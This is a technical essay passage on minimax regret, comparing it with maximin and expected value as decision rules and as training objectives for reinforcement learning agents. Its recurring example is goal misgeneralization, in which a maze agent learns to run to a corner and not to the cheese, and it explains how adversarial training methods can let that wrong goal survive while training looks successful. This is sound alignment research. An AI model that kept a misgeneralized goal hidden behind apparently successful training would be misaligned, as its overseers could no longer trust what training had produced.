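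The TU Delft slides give the most weight to independence, less to bonus invariance and none to duplicate states, and therefore favor equal probabilities. A designer worried about goal misgeneralization has reason to weigh these criteria differently. If expected-value training draws evenly from a list of mazes, adding thousands of near-copies of mazes with the cheese in the corner reduces the weight of the other mazes. Adding exact duplicates does not change worst-case regret.

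Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties for a decision rule. None of the common rules satisfies all eight. An iterated version of minimax regret does, but only in problems that meet certain conditions, which his examples show are necessary.

### The form of independence that regret satisfies

Minimax regret satisfies a weaker independence axiom, under which adding an option can't shift the choice from one existing option to another if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well as the new one. The best payoff in each state then stays the same, so the existing options keep the same regrets. The new option may itself be chosen. For example, an option that paid 7 in state 1 and 3 in state 2 would not have the highest payoff in either state, but it would beat both A and B because its regret would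 be only 1 in each state. C does not meet the condition, because its payoff in state 2 is 10, which is higher than A's or B's.

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) derives regret-based choice from a set of axioms that includes this one. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for a broader family of rules in which choosers anticipate regret, with a version of minimax regret as a special case. Hayashi's companion study of decisions over time, *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (2008), treats dependence on the available options as a "minimal" kind of context dependence.

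An option therefore cannot shift the choice if another available option is at least as good in every state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which people come to favor a product after the seller adds a slightly worse version of it. A rule that scores options by their margin over the worst available option allows the effect. A and B tie under that rule, since each is the worst option in one state. Adding an option that pays −5 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, which is worse than B in both, breaks the tie in B's favor.

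In training, then, the many incompetent policies in the option set do not affect how minimax regret ranks the others. A policy can affect that ranking only if it does better than all the others in at least one level. A policy that walks the mouse in circles never gets the highest return in a maze where another policy can reach the cheese.

Stoye also requires full independence when every option's payoff is certain, so the violations arise only under uncertainty. He uses these violations to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which the chooser assigns no definite probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) applies this idea to a chooser who has probabilities for the data from a study but not for the underlying facts. It requires full independence among options whose payoffs depend only on the data, so the chooser can violate independence only where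 the unknown facts affect the payoffs.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, start with axioms that both maximin and minimax regret satisfy, and assume that the possible payoffs in different states overlap. Maximin is then the only rule that also satisfies full independence of irrelevant alternatives and a mild axiom about risks that the chooser cannot avoid. Minimax regret is the only rule that instead satisfies a weaker form of independence and a stronger axiom about such risks.

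That stronger axiom covers cases where a fair coin decides whether the choice between A and B counts. If it doesn't count, the chooser gets 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. Averaged over the coin flip, A yields 4 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while B yields 1 and 12. Maximin switches from B to A because of payoffs the chooser could not influence. Minimax regret still picks A, since the coin only halves every regret.

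### Manski's defense

Manski (2008) gives the fullest reply to Chernoff in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*. A farmer who must decide whether to plant corn, plant soy or leave a field fallow wants a good result from those three options. What the farmer would choose from a different list does not affect the profit. Manski concludes that advice should concern only the problem the chooser actually faces, a principle he calls respect for actuality. Independence is a condition on choices from different option sets, but the farmer faces only one set.

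Manski also points out that Chernoff never argued that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. If the minimax regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, so violating independence never makes the chooser take a plainly inferior option. The economist Amartya Sen likewise argued that the context of a decision matters more than following such axioms. The game theorist Ken Binmore sided with Chernoff.

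A calculation by Anderson and Zachary offers some support for Manski. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.3286, compared with 0.3429 for minimizing the worst cost, a rule that satisfies independence. Minimizing expected cost at even odds is the best possible rule in this setting and would average 0.325, about 1 percent less than minimax regret. But random draws from such a narrow range never produce an option as extreme as C.

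Manski's test is also weak. Neither A nor B is plainly inferior, so a rule that chose between them alphabetically would pass. The planner's two decisions also pass, because approving Y alone does better in scenario 3 and approving both X and Y does better in scenarios 1 and 2. Respect for actuality therefore gives no reason to object when a competitor's unused proposal determines which decision the planner makes.

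Another difficulty is deciding what belongs in the option set. If it includes everything the farmer could do, it includes schemes that would pay enormously in one kind of weather and cause bankruptcy in every other. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) assumes that the payoffs in an option set have an upper bound, because regret is otherwise undefined. Even with a bound, the most extreme scheme in the set may set the benchmark. Leaving such schemes out is sensible, but the farmer's choice then depends on the judgment of whoever decides which options to include.

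Manski acknowledges that minimax regret violates a stricter version of his principle, under which a rule may use only each option's complete set of payoffs. With A, B and C, the benchmark combines A's 8 in state 1 with C's 10 in state 2, and no option offers both. Manski doesn't count this against the rule, but it is why the choice depends on C. If one option gave both payoffs, it would have no regret, and adding an option that never did better could not displace it.

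### When the dependence disappears in training

An agent that can tell the two states apart has no regret if it takes A in state 1 and B in state 2. If C is also available, its best policy takes C in state 2 instead, for a return of 10, and again has no regret. It never takes C in state 1, where it would lose 100. C is no longer irrelevant, since the agent uses it.

The general result follows from the definition of regret. Let P be a set of policies, and let Q be P plus some new policies. Suppose each set contains a policy with zero regret in every level relative to the others in that set.

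1. Regret is never negative, so minimax regret picks exactly the policies with zero regret in every level.
2. Suppose it picks a policy from Q that was already in P. That policy achieves the best return in Q in every level. Since P also contains it, the best return in each level must be the same for P and Q.
3. Every policy in P therefore has the same regret whether the comparison set is P or Q. The rule picks the same policies from P in both cases.
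4. The only other possibility is that the rule picks only new policies from Q, which independence allows.

Adding policies can therefore never shift the choice from one old policy to another. Anderson and Zachary's construction fails here because an agent that sees the level can copy the rival on levels where the rival does well and do something else on levels where the rival does badly.

Because real training does not reach zero regret, the ranking of imperfect policies can still depend on which other policies are available. Suppose policy F has a regret of 0 in one maze and 0.04 in another, while policy G has regrets of 0.06 and 0. F has the lower worst-case regret. If new policies raise the best return in the second maze by 0.06, F's worst-case regret becomes 0.10 and G's stays at 0.06, so G now ranks higher. This matters less as training improves, because the policies being compared are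 then all nearly optimal in every level.

### Where the dependence returns

The same reasoning implies that the dependence can return whenever no single policy achieves the best return in every level. This can happen when relevant facts are hidden from the agent. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a blind bend and cannot tell whether the road beyond is busy (state 1) or empty (state 2). It can drive slowly (A), drive faster (B) or go flat out (C), with the same payoffs as before. If only A and B are available, minimax regret trains the car to drive slowly 60 percent of the time. If C is also available, the car learns to choose B every time. It never goes flat out, but its regret on an empty road is now measured against going flat out, and B comes closer to that benchmark than A does.

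The effect could extend to open roads, where the car can see everything. C raises the lowest achievable worst-case regret from 2.4 to 6, so minimax regret would permit losses of up to 6 even there. The refinement by Beukman and colleagues, which then reduces regret in the remaining levels, should prevent this, but it could also make the dependence visible in the car's behavior. If the car can see that a speed limiter prevents it from going flat out on some roads, it would drive slowly at blind bends 60 percent of the time on those roads and never on the others. An expected-value maximizer at even odds would drive slowly at blind bends on both kinds of road.

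As with the two identical doors, a designer who knows how often the road is empty can remove the problem by treating the busy and empty roads as one level. Going flat out (C) is then the best option only if the chance of an empty road exceeds 102/108, or about 94 percent. Below that, C never sets the benchmark, so it has no effect on the minimax regret choice.

Limited memory should have the same effect as limited observation. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a maze shows which of two doors has the cheese behind it, but the mouse reaches the doors after the sign is out of sight. A mouse without memory can only guess, even though a mouse with memory could have zero regret. Similarly, a network too small to learn the best behavior for every maze has to trade performance in some mazes against performance in others, even if it sees everything. The best trade under minimax regret depends on how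 well specialized policies could do in each maze.

The designer may also change which policies set the benchmark without giving the agent the same abilities. In the method of Dennis and colleagues, a second agent supplies the benchmark. Suppose only the second agent has a map, and the map adds 0.5 to the return in some mazes. The first agent's regret in those mazes is then at least 0.5, however well it trains. If it misses the cheese in 40 percent of runs elsewhere, its regret there is only about 0.4, so the adversary would keep choosing the mazes where the map helps, and training would not correct the agent's wrong goal.

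Forbidden behavior can distort the benchmark in the same way. Suppose the mouse could reach the cheese sooner in some mazes by gnawing through a power cable, but the designer installs a filter that blocks gnawing. If gnawing would earn 1 in those mazes and the best permitted route earns 0.6, every permitted policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.4. A policy can then be optimal under minimax regret even if it loses up to 0.4 in every other maze. If the benchmark includes only permitted policies and the mouse sees the whole maze, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.

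A sensible precaution would be to give the second agent the same sensors, memory and filter as the first. This should solve the problems with the map and the power cable, but not the one with the blind bend. If the adversary keeps proposing empty roads, the second agent can learn to go at full speed without ever seeing beyond the bend.

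## Cycles in pairwise comparison

A ranking is transitive if, whenever it puts Z above Y and Y above X, it also puts Z above X. Minimax regret can violate transitivity when a chooser compares options two at a time. Suppose that across three states, X has payoffs of 0, 1 and 3, Y has 3, 0 and 1, and Z has 1, 3 and 0.

| Available options | Best payoff in states 1, 2 and 3 | Largest regrets | Choice |
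|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3, 1, 3 | X 3, Y 2 | Y |
| Y and Z | 3, 3, 1 | Y 3, Z 2 | Z |
| Z and X | 1, 3, 3 | Z 3, X 2 | X |
| X, Y and Z | 3, 3, 3 | 3 each | Tie |

Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. When all three are available, they tie. A chooser who can randomize does better by picking each option with probability 1/3, which yields 4/3 on average in every state and lowers the worst regret to 5/3. Each option's regrets add up to 5 over the three states, so every mixture's regret averages 5/3 per state, and no mixture can have a worst regret below that.

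Neither maximin nor expected value can produce a cycle, because each gives an option the same score regardless of the alternatives. Here, every option has a lowest payoff of 0 and, with equal probabilities, an average payoff of 4/3.

A cycle under minimax regret requires at least three states. With only two states, if each option is better in one of them, the rule picks the option with the bigger lead. That option also has the higher total payoff, and a ranking by total payoff cannot contain a cycle. With three states, the rule still compares only the biggest lead on each side, so it can leave out a smaller one. For example, if Y leads X by 3 in state 1 but trails by 1 in state 2 and by 2 in state 3, their totals are equal, but the rule picks Y because it ignores the deficit of 1.

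### Why a fixed option set has no cycles

Within any one option set, minimax regret ranks the options by a single number, their largest regret, so the ranking is transitive. The cycle appears only when someone combines results from different option sets. Y's largest regret is 2 when the alternative is X and 3 when the alternative is Z, because changing the alternative changes the best available payoffs.

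Anderson and Zachary give a similar three-way cycle and attribute it to the failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If removing an option never changed how the others compared, the ranking of all three would also determine the ranking of each pair, and there could be no cycle. Galeazzi and Marti point out that, for this reason, no single preference ranking can represent regret minimization. A full description has to list the choice for every option set separately.

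### The money pump

Philosophers usually object to cyclic preferences because someone could exploit a chooser who has them. Suppose a chooser holds X and judges each trade by minimax regret between the two options involved. A trader offers Y in exchange for X and a fee of 0.4. The fee lowers Y's payoff by 0.4 in every state, so Y's largest regret rises to 2.4, X's falls to 2.6, and the chooser accepts. The trader then offers Z for Y and X for Z on the same terms. After three trades the chooser holds X again and has paid 1.2, and the trader can start over. Any fee below 0.5 would work.

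Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out the premises needed to conclude that such preferences are irrational. Applied to this case, the main ones are:

1. The chooser prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z.
2. Each preference has some margin, so the chooser will pay a little to act on it.
3. Only the options that are still open matter at each step.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
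5. If some possible situation would force a chooser with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational, even if the situation never arises.

The simple version of the pump doesn't show that a chooser would knowingly trade its way to a loss. A chooser who knows about all three offers can reason backward from the last one. If it held Z, it would accept the final trade and end up with X, minus the fees. It prefers Y to that, so it stops after the first trade and keeps Y. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version.

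*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a money pump that works even against a chooser who reasons backward. The trader first asks for 0.4 to let the chooser keep X. If the chooser refuses, the trader offers a free swap of X for Z, and if the chooser refuses that too, a free swap of X for Y. The chooser would accept the last offer and end up with Y. It prefers Z to Y, so it would accept the swap for Z before reaching that point. It prefers X minus 0.4 to Z, so it pays the fee at once, although it could have kept X for free by refusing every offer.

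### What it costs to compare whole plans

A minimax regret chooser can avoid both pumps by listing every plan at the start and comparing them as one option set. Paying 0.4 to keep X yields 0.4 less in every state than refusing all offers, and making all three trades yields 1.2 less. Each plan's largest regret is higher by the same amount, so the chooser never picks either.

The chooser must then stick to the plan. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) shows how this can fail, using the example of a student who has an exam in two days and can either study or play on each day. The payoffs below satisfy the example's conditions.

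| Plan | Payoff, easy exam | Payoff, hard exam | Largest regret among all three plans | Largest regret among plans left on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 6 | 5 | n/a |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, the student plans to play and then study. Once she has played, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops the plan of studying on both days from the comparison, playing again has the lower regret, so she procrastinates. If she keeps it in, the regret is still 3 for studying and 4 for playing again, so she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals cannot happen if the chooser keeps all the original plans in the comparison and learns nothing new.

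However, her choice now depends on options she no longer has. Suppose a second student could not have studied on the first day because the library had lent out the textbook. She would plan to play on both days. On the second day, the two students face the same choices with the same payoffs, yet one studies and the other plays. This violates Gustafsson's third premise. It also fits poorly with Manski's defense of minimax regret, in which he argues that advice should concern only the options a chooser has.

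Philosophers disagree about whether this drawback is acceptable. In *Money pump with foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) agrees that nobody can exploit a chooser who resolutely follows a plan. But he argues that rationality does not require such resolve, because rationality applies to individual actions, not whole sequences. He also questions whether being exploitable proves someone irrational. Gustafsson defends the third premise and rejects resolute choice as a way to escape the money pump.

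None of this is a problem for a designer who chooses one policy from a fixed set, because the ranking is transitive and nobody is offering trades. The argument is relevant to training only if the designer or the training program makes a series of comparisons in which the alternatives change.

### Regret theory is a different theory

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, also allows cycles. David Bell published a similar idea the same year. They wanted to explain how people choose between gambles, including choices that expected value does not predict. Anderson and Zachary note that economists still debate how well the evidence supports the theory.

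Regret theory assumes that the chooser knows the probability of each state. In a simple form, a person prefers Y to X if the following sum over states is positive:

sum of p(s) · f(payoff of Y in s − payoff of X in s)

The function f gives large differences more than proportional weight. It might, for example, square each difference and keep its sign. If the three states are equally likely, comparing Y with X gives (9 − 1 − 4)/3, or 4/3, so the person prefers Y. The other two pairs give the same result, which produces the same cycle as minimax regret.

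The cycle under minimax regret comes from changing the benchmark as options enter and leave the set, whereas the cycle under regret theory comes from the shape of f. If f returned just the difference, the sum would be 0 for every pair and the person would be indifferent, as under expected value. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) proves that the preferences are transitive only if f has one particular form. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) finds that people who care about what the rejected option would have produced can have cyclic preferences even if every choice is between two options and the same utility function applies throughout.

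An experiment showing that people have cyclic preferences would therefore not be evidence about minimax regret as a training objective. Fixing the option set also would not remove the cycles in regret theory, because the theory defines preferences pair by pair.

### PAIRED and the second agent

Training can involve pairwise comparison when the program measures regret against another policy instead of the best possible one. Dennis and colleagues named their 2020 method PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is the second agent that supplies the benchmark. The basic measure of regret in a level is:

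measured regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

This equals the true regret only if the antagonist achieves the best possible return in that level. Otherwise, the protagonist's score depends on what the antagonist has learned so far. Suppose X, Y and Z are policies and the three states are levels.

| Antagonist's policy | Largest measured regret, protagonist X | Largest measured regret, protagonist Y | Largest measured regret, protagonist Z |
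|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each row is a transitive ranking, but the ranking changes with the antagonist. If the protagonist copies Y, the antagonist and the adversary can restore a measured regret of 3 by switching to Z and level 2. If the protagonist then copies Z, they can switch to X and level 3. The protagonist could repeat this cycle indefinitely, eliminating its measured regret with each switch while its true worst-case regret stayed at 3. This is an inference from the definition of measured regret, and Dennis and colleagues do not report such a loop.

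Dennis and colleagues' main theorem covers final outcomes in which each side is already playing its best response, so it does not apply to the loop. They prove only a weaker result without assuming that the antagonist and the adversary coordinate: at such an outcome, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

That may not help much if the antagonist has the wrong goal. Suppose both agents always run to the corner, and the adversary proposes only mazes with the cheese there. Neither agent can do better in those mazes by changing its policy. The adversary can't gain by moving the cheese either, since both agents would miss it and the measured regret would still be 0. The outcome is stable, and the protagonist does as well as the antagonist in every maze despite having learned the wrong goal. To expose the problem, the adversary would have to move the cheese while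 the antagonist learned to find it. This example is also an inference, but it shows why the assumption of coordination matters for alignment. Of the two problems with a learned benchmark, this one seems more serious, because training that has settled on a wrong goal looks successful.

Dennis and colleagues also tested Flexible PAIRED, in which the antagonist is whichever of two agents is currently doing better. It could still solve complex test mazes, but it performed worse than the version with a fixed antagonist. They suggest that the loss of coordination caused the drop in performance. The result does not show that the agents were cycling.

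### Keeping the checkpoint that beats the last

Designers often save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a designer replaces the old checkpoint with a new one only if the new one has a lower largest regret when the two are compared with each other. Y would then replace X, Z would replace Y, and X would replace Z.

The selection could also make the agent worse, as in the money pump. If each new checkpoint also loses 0.4 of return in every level, it still passes the test. After three replacements, the policy's return is 1.2 lower than the original X's in every level, although each checkpoint beat the one before. This too follows from the arithmetic, and no one has observed it in these methods. Comparing checkpoints by average return on a fixed set of test levels would avoid the problem, since each checkpoint would then have a single score.

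### A fixed benchmark for each level

Measuring regret against a fixed best return for each level also gives every policy a single score, which rules out cycles in the ranking. In some experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a graph algorithm computes the exact best return for each level. In the example, this benchmark would be 3 in every level. X, Y and Z would all score 3, and a copy of Y whose return was 0.4 lower in every level would score 3.4, so the designer would reject it at the first step.

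To prevent cycles, the benchmark must stay the same, but it doesn't have to be exact. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for football situations where a trained agent does worse than a chosen reference policy. If the designer used one such reference to rank several agents, the ranking would be transitive even if the reference played badly. It could still miss failures that the agents shared with the reference.

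The benchmark that takes less compute, the highest return recorded so far in a level, can only rise. Suppose training passes through X, Y and Z in turn. The best returns recorded in the three levels are 0, 1 and 3 after X, then 3, 1 and 3 after Y, and 3 in every level after Z. All three policies then have a maximum regret of 3, so repeating the cycle cannot look like progress. Keeping this record is like the student's decision to keep abandoned plans in the comparison. It seems easier to justify here, because an agent could relearn the behavior of a discarded checkpoint, whereas the student cannot get the first day back.

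Even an exact benchmark guarantees only a consistent ranking. The agent could still move from X to Y to Z as the adversary changed levels, but its worst-case regret would stay at 3, so the designer could see that training was making no progress. An agent that can tell the levels apart can avoid the cycle by acting like Y in level 1, Z in level 2 and X in level 3. That policy earns 3 in every level and has no regret against X, Y or Z, so even a designer who compared checkpoints in pairs would never replace it with one of them.

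## Whether minimax regret is too cautious or not cautious enough

With a fixed option set and benchmark, minimax regret scores every policy consistently, but only by its worst level. Critics often call rules of this kind too cautious, some because they can lead a chooser to ignore evidence, and others because they disregard how an option does outside its worst cases. Minimax regret also faces the complaint that it is not cautious enough, because it treats a missed gain as seriously as a harm of the same size and so can favor a dangerous gamble.

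### When evidence has no value

In Savage's ladder example, a maximin chooser ignores free evidence. Another of his examples shows how regret changes the value of evidence. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and the chooser must guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and looking at one coin first costs 1. Whatever the guess, the chooser also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

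Under maximin, the tax determines the choice. If the odd coin is a penny, nobody can end up with more than −10. Guessing "penny" without looking guarantees −10, since a wrong guess when the odd coin is a dime still leaves 12. Looking at a coin would lower the guarantee to −11, and a maximin chooser would not pay even 0.01 to see all three coins.

The tax and the bonus don't affect regret because they are the same for every option. Without looking, the chooser's best strategy is to choose between the two guesses at random, for an average regret of 4. With looking, the chooser can inspect one of the three coins at random and guess the opposite denomination. That guess is wrong only if the inspected coin is the odd one, so the average regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. This is less than 4, so the minimax regret chooser pays to look.

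Manski gives a medical version, in which a planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment and has trial results for a new one. Suppose the known rate is 50 percent and the planner considers a plan to adopt the new treatment only if it cures all 1,000 trial patients. If the new treatment's true success rate is 49 percent, it could still cure all of them by luck, so the plan's average success rate would be slightly below 50 percent. Maximin therefore rejects the plan and keeps the old treatment whatever the trial shows. The minimax regret rule is roughly to adopt the new treatment if its success rate in the trial is higher than the old treatment's known rate.

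Savage concluded that the charge of excessive pessimism applies to maximin but not to minimax regret. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives a counterexample where the charge applies to minimax regret but not to maximin. The table shows a problem of this type, made by adding a third state to options A and B.

| Option | Payoff, state 1 | Payoff, state 2 | Payoff, state 3 |
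|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the chooser can pay to learn whether state 3 holds. Without that information, the best mixture under minimax regret still takes A 60 percent of the time, with average regrets of 2.4, 2.4 and 1.8 in the three states. If the chooser learned that state 3 held, it could take B and have no regret, but if it learned that state 3 did not hold, it would still face a regret of 2.4. The information is therefore worth nothing under minimax regret, because the worst regret stays the same. A maximin chooser would pay up to 0.33 for it, and an expected-value chooser who thought the three states equally likely would pay up to 0.67.

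In *Minimax and the Value of Information*, Sadler (2012) defends a weaker form of Savage's distinction. In some problems no experiment is worth anything to a maximin chooser, but it is always possible to devise one that a minimax regret chooser would pay for. Sadler also points out that a Bayesian will refuse to pay for some relevant experiments.

Manski lists another case against minimax regret, which Stoye identified in 2009. If patients differ on a continuous measure such as weight, and the planner assumes nothing about how a treatment's effect varies with it, the rule's choice of treatment does not depend on the trial results. No future patient will weigh exactly the same as a trial patient, so without such an assumption the trial data provide no information about future patients. The pessimism comes from the planner's refusal to assume anything. A designer who treated every maze as unrelated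 to every other would have the same problem.

### Why maximin cannot correct a wrong goal

An unsolvable level affects maximin training in the same way as the tax on the odd penny. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in an appendix that maximin permits goal misgeneralization. They define a return floor as the best return that any policy can achieve in the least rewarding level. No policy can guarantee more than the floor, so any policy whose return is at least that high in every level is optimal under maximin. They prove that some maximin policy gets, in each level in deployment, the lowest return that any policy can get without going below the floor.

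If walls cut off the cheese in even one maze, the worst-case score is 0 whatever the mouse does. A mouse that always runs to the corner and one that stands still are then both optimal under maximin.

Removing the unsolvable mazes has limited benefit because the floor rises only to the best return possible in the hardest remaining maze. Suppose the cheese in that maze is so far away that the best discounted return is 0.05. In another maze, the mouse could earn 0.95 by going to the cheese. If it runs to the empty corner 94 percent of the time and to the cheese 6 percent of the time, it averages 0.057, which satisfies maximin because it exceeds 0.05. Its regret is 0.893, so a regret-maximizing adversary would choose this maze. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, maximin training failed to make agents competent even in levels where the two goals agree.

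Anderson and Zachary describe the same weakness in planning. If every decision does badly in some disaster scenario, a planner who minimizes the worst cost will choose the decision that does slightly better in that scenario, even if another is much better in all the others. The costs that make it a disaster may be unrelated to the decision. A planner deciding how many power stations Britain needs would have to estimate the cost of converting home heating to hydrogen, because that could determine which scenario is the most expensive. To minimize the worst regret, the planner needs only the differences in cost between decisions within each scenario.

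Puppe and Schlag consider a firm whose profit in a recession is always lower than its profit in a boom. Suppose one plan yields 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second plan because it compares the plans only by their profits in a recession. Minimax regret picks the first, which gives up 1 in a recession to gain 10 in a boom. If the second plan yielded 19.5 in a boom, minimax regret would pick it instead, because its largest regret would be only 0.5.

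### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret in supervised learning

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, compare the two kinds of caution for models that learn from a fixed set of examples. They assume the data a model receives in use may come from any of several distributions. The usual robust method minimizes the model's largest average loss on any one of those distributions, which is maximin with losses instead of payoffs. They propose minimizing the largest regret instead. The regret on a distribution is the model's loss minus the lowest loss any available model could achieve there.

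In their first example, a model predicts the outcome of a biased coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The model must always give the same number f, and its loss is the squared error. If the chance of heads is μ, the average loss is

(f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The second term is noise that no prediction can remove, and it is largest for a fair coin. The model's only information about μ is that it is between 0.5 and 1.

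| Method | Prediction | Loss if μ = 0.5 | Loss if μ = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize largest loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimize largest regret | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Minimizing the largest loss gives the best prediction for a fair coin, where the noise is worst, but a poor one for a coin that always lands heads. The fair coin thus has much the same effect as an unsolvable maze. Minimizing the largest regret instead cuts that regret to a quarter of what it is when minimizing loss, though it gives a worse prediction when μ, the probability of heads, is below 0.625.

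Agarwal and Zhang also give an example, with three models and two distributions, where they think minimizing worst-case loss leads to the better choice. The table uses 0.01 for a small constant in their example.

| Model | Loss, distribution 1 | Loss, distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

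Model 3 is almost as good as model 2 on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2, but minimax regret picks model 2. This happens because model 1, perhaps by overfitting, has no loss on distribution 1, which raises the regret of the other two models there by 0.5. Without model 1, the largest regret would be 0.5 for model 2 and 0.01 for model 3, so minimax regret would pick model 3.

In this example, the choice under minimax regret depends on unchosen options and also ignores a large difference, as the choice under maximin can. A difference of 0.01 in the largest regrets decides between models 2 and 3, while a difference of 0.5 on distribution 2 has no effect.

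### How few scenarios can fix a choice

Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision consists of setting n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax regret choice, however many the planner has listed. The planner could delete the others without changing the decision. The result also holds for minimizing the worst cost.

Suppose a planner must choose the capacity of an electricity system, and regret is the gap between capacity and demand. Demand ranges from 40 to 60 gigawatts across nineteen scenarios and is 100 in a twentieth. The minimax regret choice is 70, halfway between the lowest and highest demand, with a regret of 30 at each end. The other scenarios don't affect the choice. If the planner drops the scenario with demand at 100, the choice falls to 50.

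The proof extends this reasoning to choices with more dimensions. At the best choice, no small change can reduce regret in all of the worst scenarios at once, since otherwise the planner would make that change. When the choice is a single number, the planner can only move it up or down, and one scenario can block each direction. In two dimensions, three scenarios can block every direction, like the sides of a triangle, and in n dimensions n + 1 are enough. The result requires that the possible choices form a range without gaps or dents, that the best choice is unique, and that the choices keeping regret below any given level also form such a range. The result can fail when the planner must accept or reject whole projects. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects where five scenarios all matter.

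They conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. As a compromise, they suggest that planners pick some core scenarios, group more extreme variants around each, and set limits on how likely the variants are relative to the core. At most n + 1 of these groups then determine the decision, but each group can contribute many scenarios.

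The bound is of little use for a neural network, which may have millions of parameters and whose regret may not satisfy the conditions. It is more useful for mixtures of a few fixed policies. A mixture of m policies has m − 1 free weights, so at most m levels determine the best mixture when the conditions hold. A mixture of A and B has one free weight, which two states determine.

Whether neglecting the other levels does harm depends on how much regret remains in the worst ones. If an agent can reach zero regret everywhere, each level in turn becomes the worst until the agent masters it. But if some levels have regret that the agent cannot eliminate, the adversary may keep choosing those levels indefinitely.

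### Stalled learning

In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, guessing leaves a regret of 1, while regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9. A mouse can therefore fail in every ordinary maze and still satisfy minimax regret, and training gives it no incentive to improve.

The adversary looks for the highest regret, so it settles on the two T-mazes and proposes each half the time. The mouse already does as well as it can there, so the regret stays the same and neither side has a reason to change. The ordinary mazes drop out of training, although the mouse could still learn a great deal from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It happens because regret measures how far a policy's return is from the best possible return, not how much the agent could still improve.

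This is a serious gap for goal misgeneralization. Suppose the mouse runs to the corner in ordinary mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Its regret there is up to 0.9, nearly the whole value of the cheese, but the adversary still chooses the T-mazes. The wrong goal can survive indefinitely even if the adversary works perfectly and the designer measures regret exactly. The bound in Theorem 3 allows for this because it weakens by the irreducible regret gap.

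Expected-value training avoids this stall. If a tenth of its training levels are T-mazes, the mouse can still learn from the other nine-tenths. Expected-value training has its own weakness when distinguishing levels are rare, but it doesn't stop training on a whole class of levels because another class has higher regret.

### A refinement in stages

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. The word "Bayesian" refers to a link with rational updating of beliefs. Their method applies minimax regret repeatedly, each time to fewer levels:

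1. The agent and the adversary play the ordinary minimax regret game until neither can improve. In the example, the adversary settles on the T-mazes and the mouse learns to guess.
2. The designer fixes the agent's behavior for every history, meaning every sequence of observations and actions, that it could encounter in the levels the adversary chose. The mouse must now keep guessing in T-mazes.
3. The adversary may no longer choose those levels. It looks for the highest regret among the rest, and the agent may change its behavior only in histories that the designer has not fixed. The mouse now trains in ordinary mazes.
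4. The designer then fixes the new behavior as well, removes the new levels, and repeats the process until the adversaries have chosen every level.

These restrictions keep regret in the earlier levels the same, because the agent's behavior there cannot change. The largest regret in the remaining levels cannot rise from one stage to the next, because the agent can always keep its current policy. The final policy therefore still satisfies minimax regret over all levels, and it may do much better in many of them. In the example, regret stays at 1 in the T-mazes and can fall from 0.9 to 0 in the ordinary mazes, which rules out the corner-seeking mouse.

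Behavior fixed at an early stage can limit what the agent achieves later. If an ordinary maze looked exactly like a T-maze up to the junction, the mouse would have to guess there too, even if a wrong turn lost it a lot of reward.

A more demanding refinement would break every tie by comparing the second-worst levels, then the third-worst, and so on. Beukman and colleagues leave that for future work. Their refinement compares only levels that the agent can distinguish from those chosen earlier.

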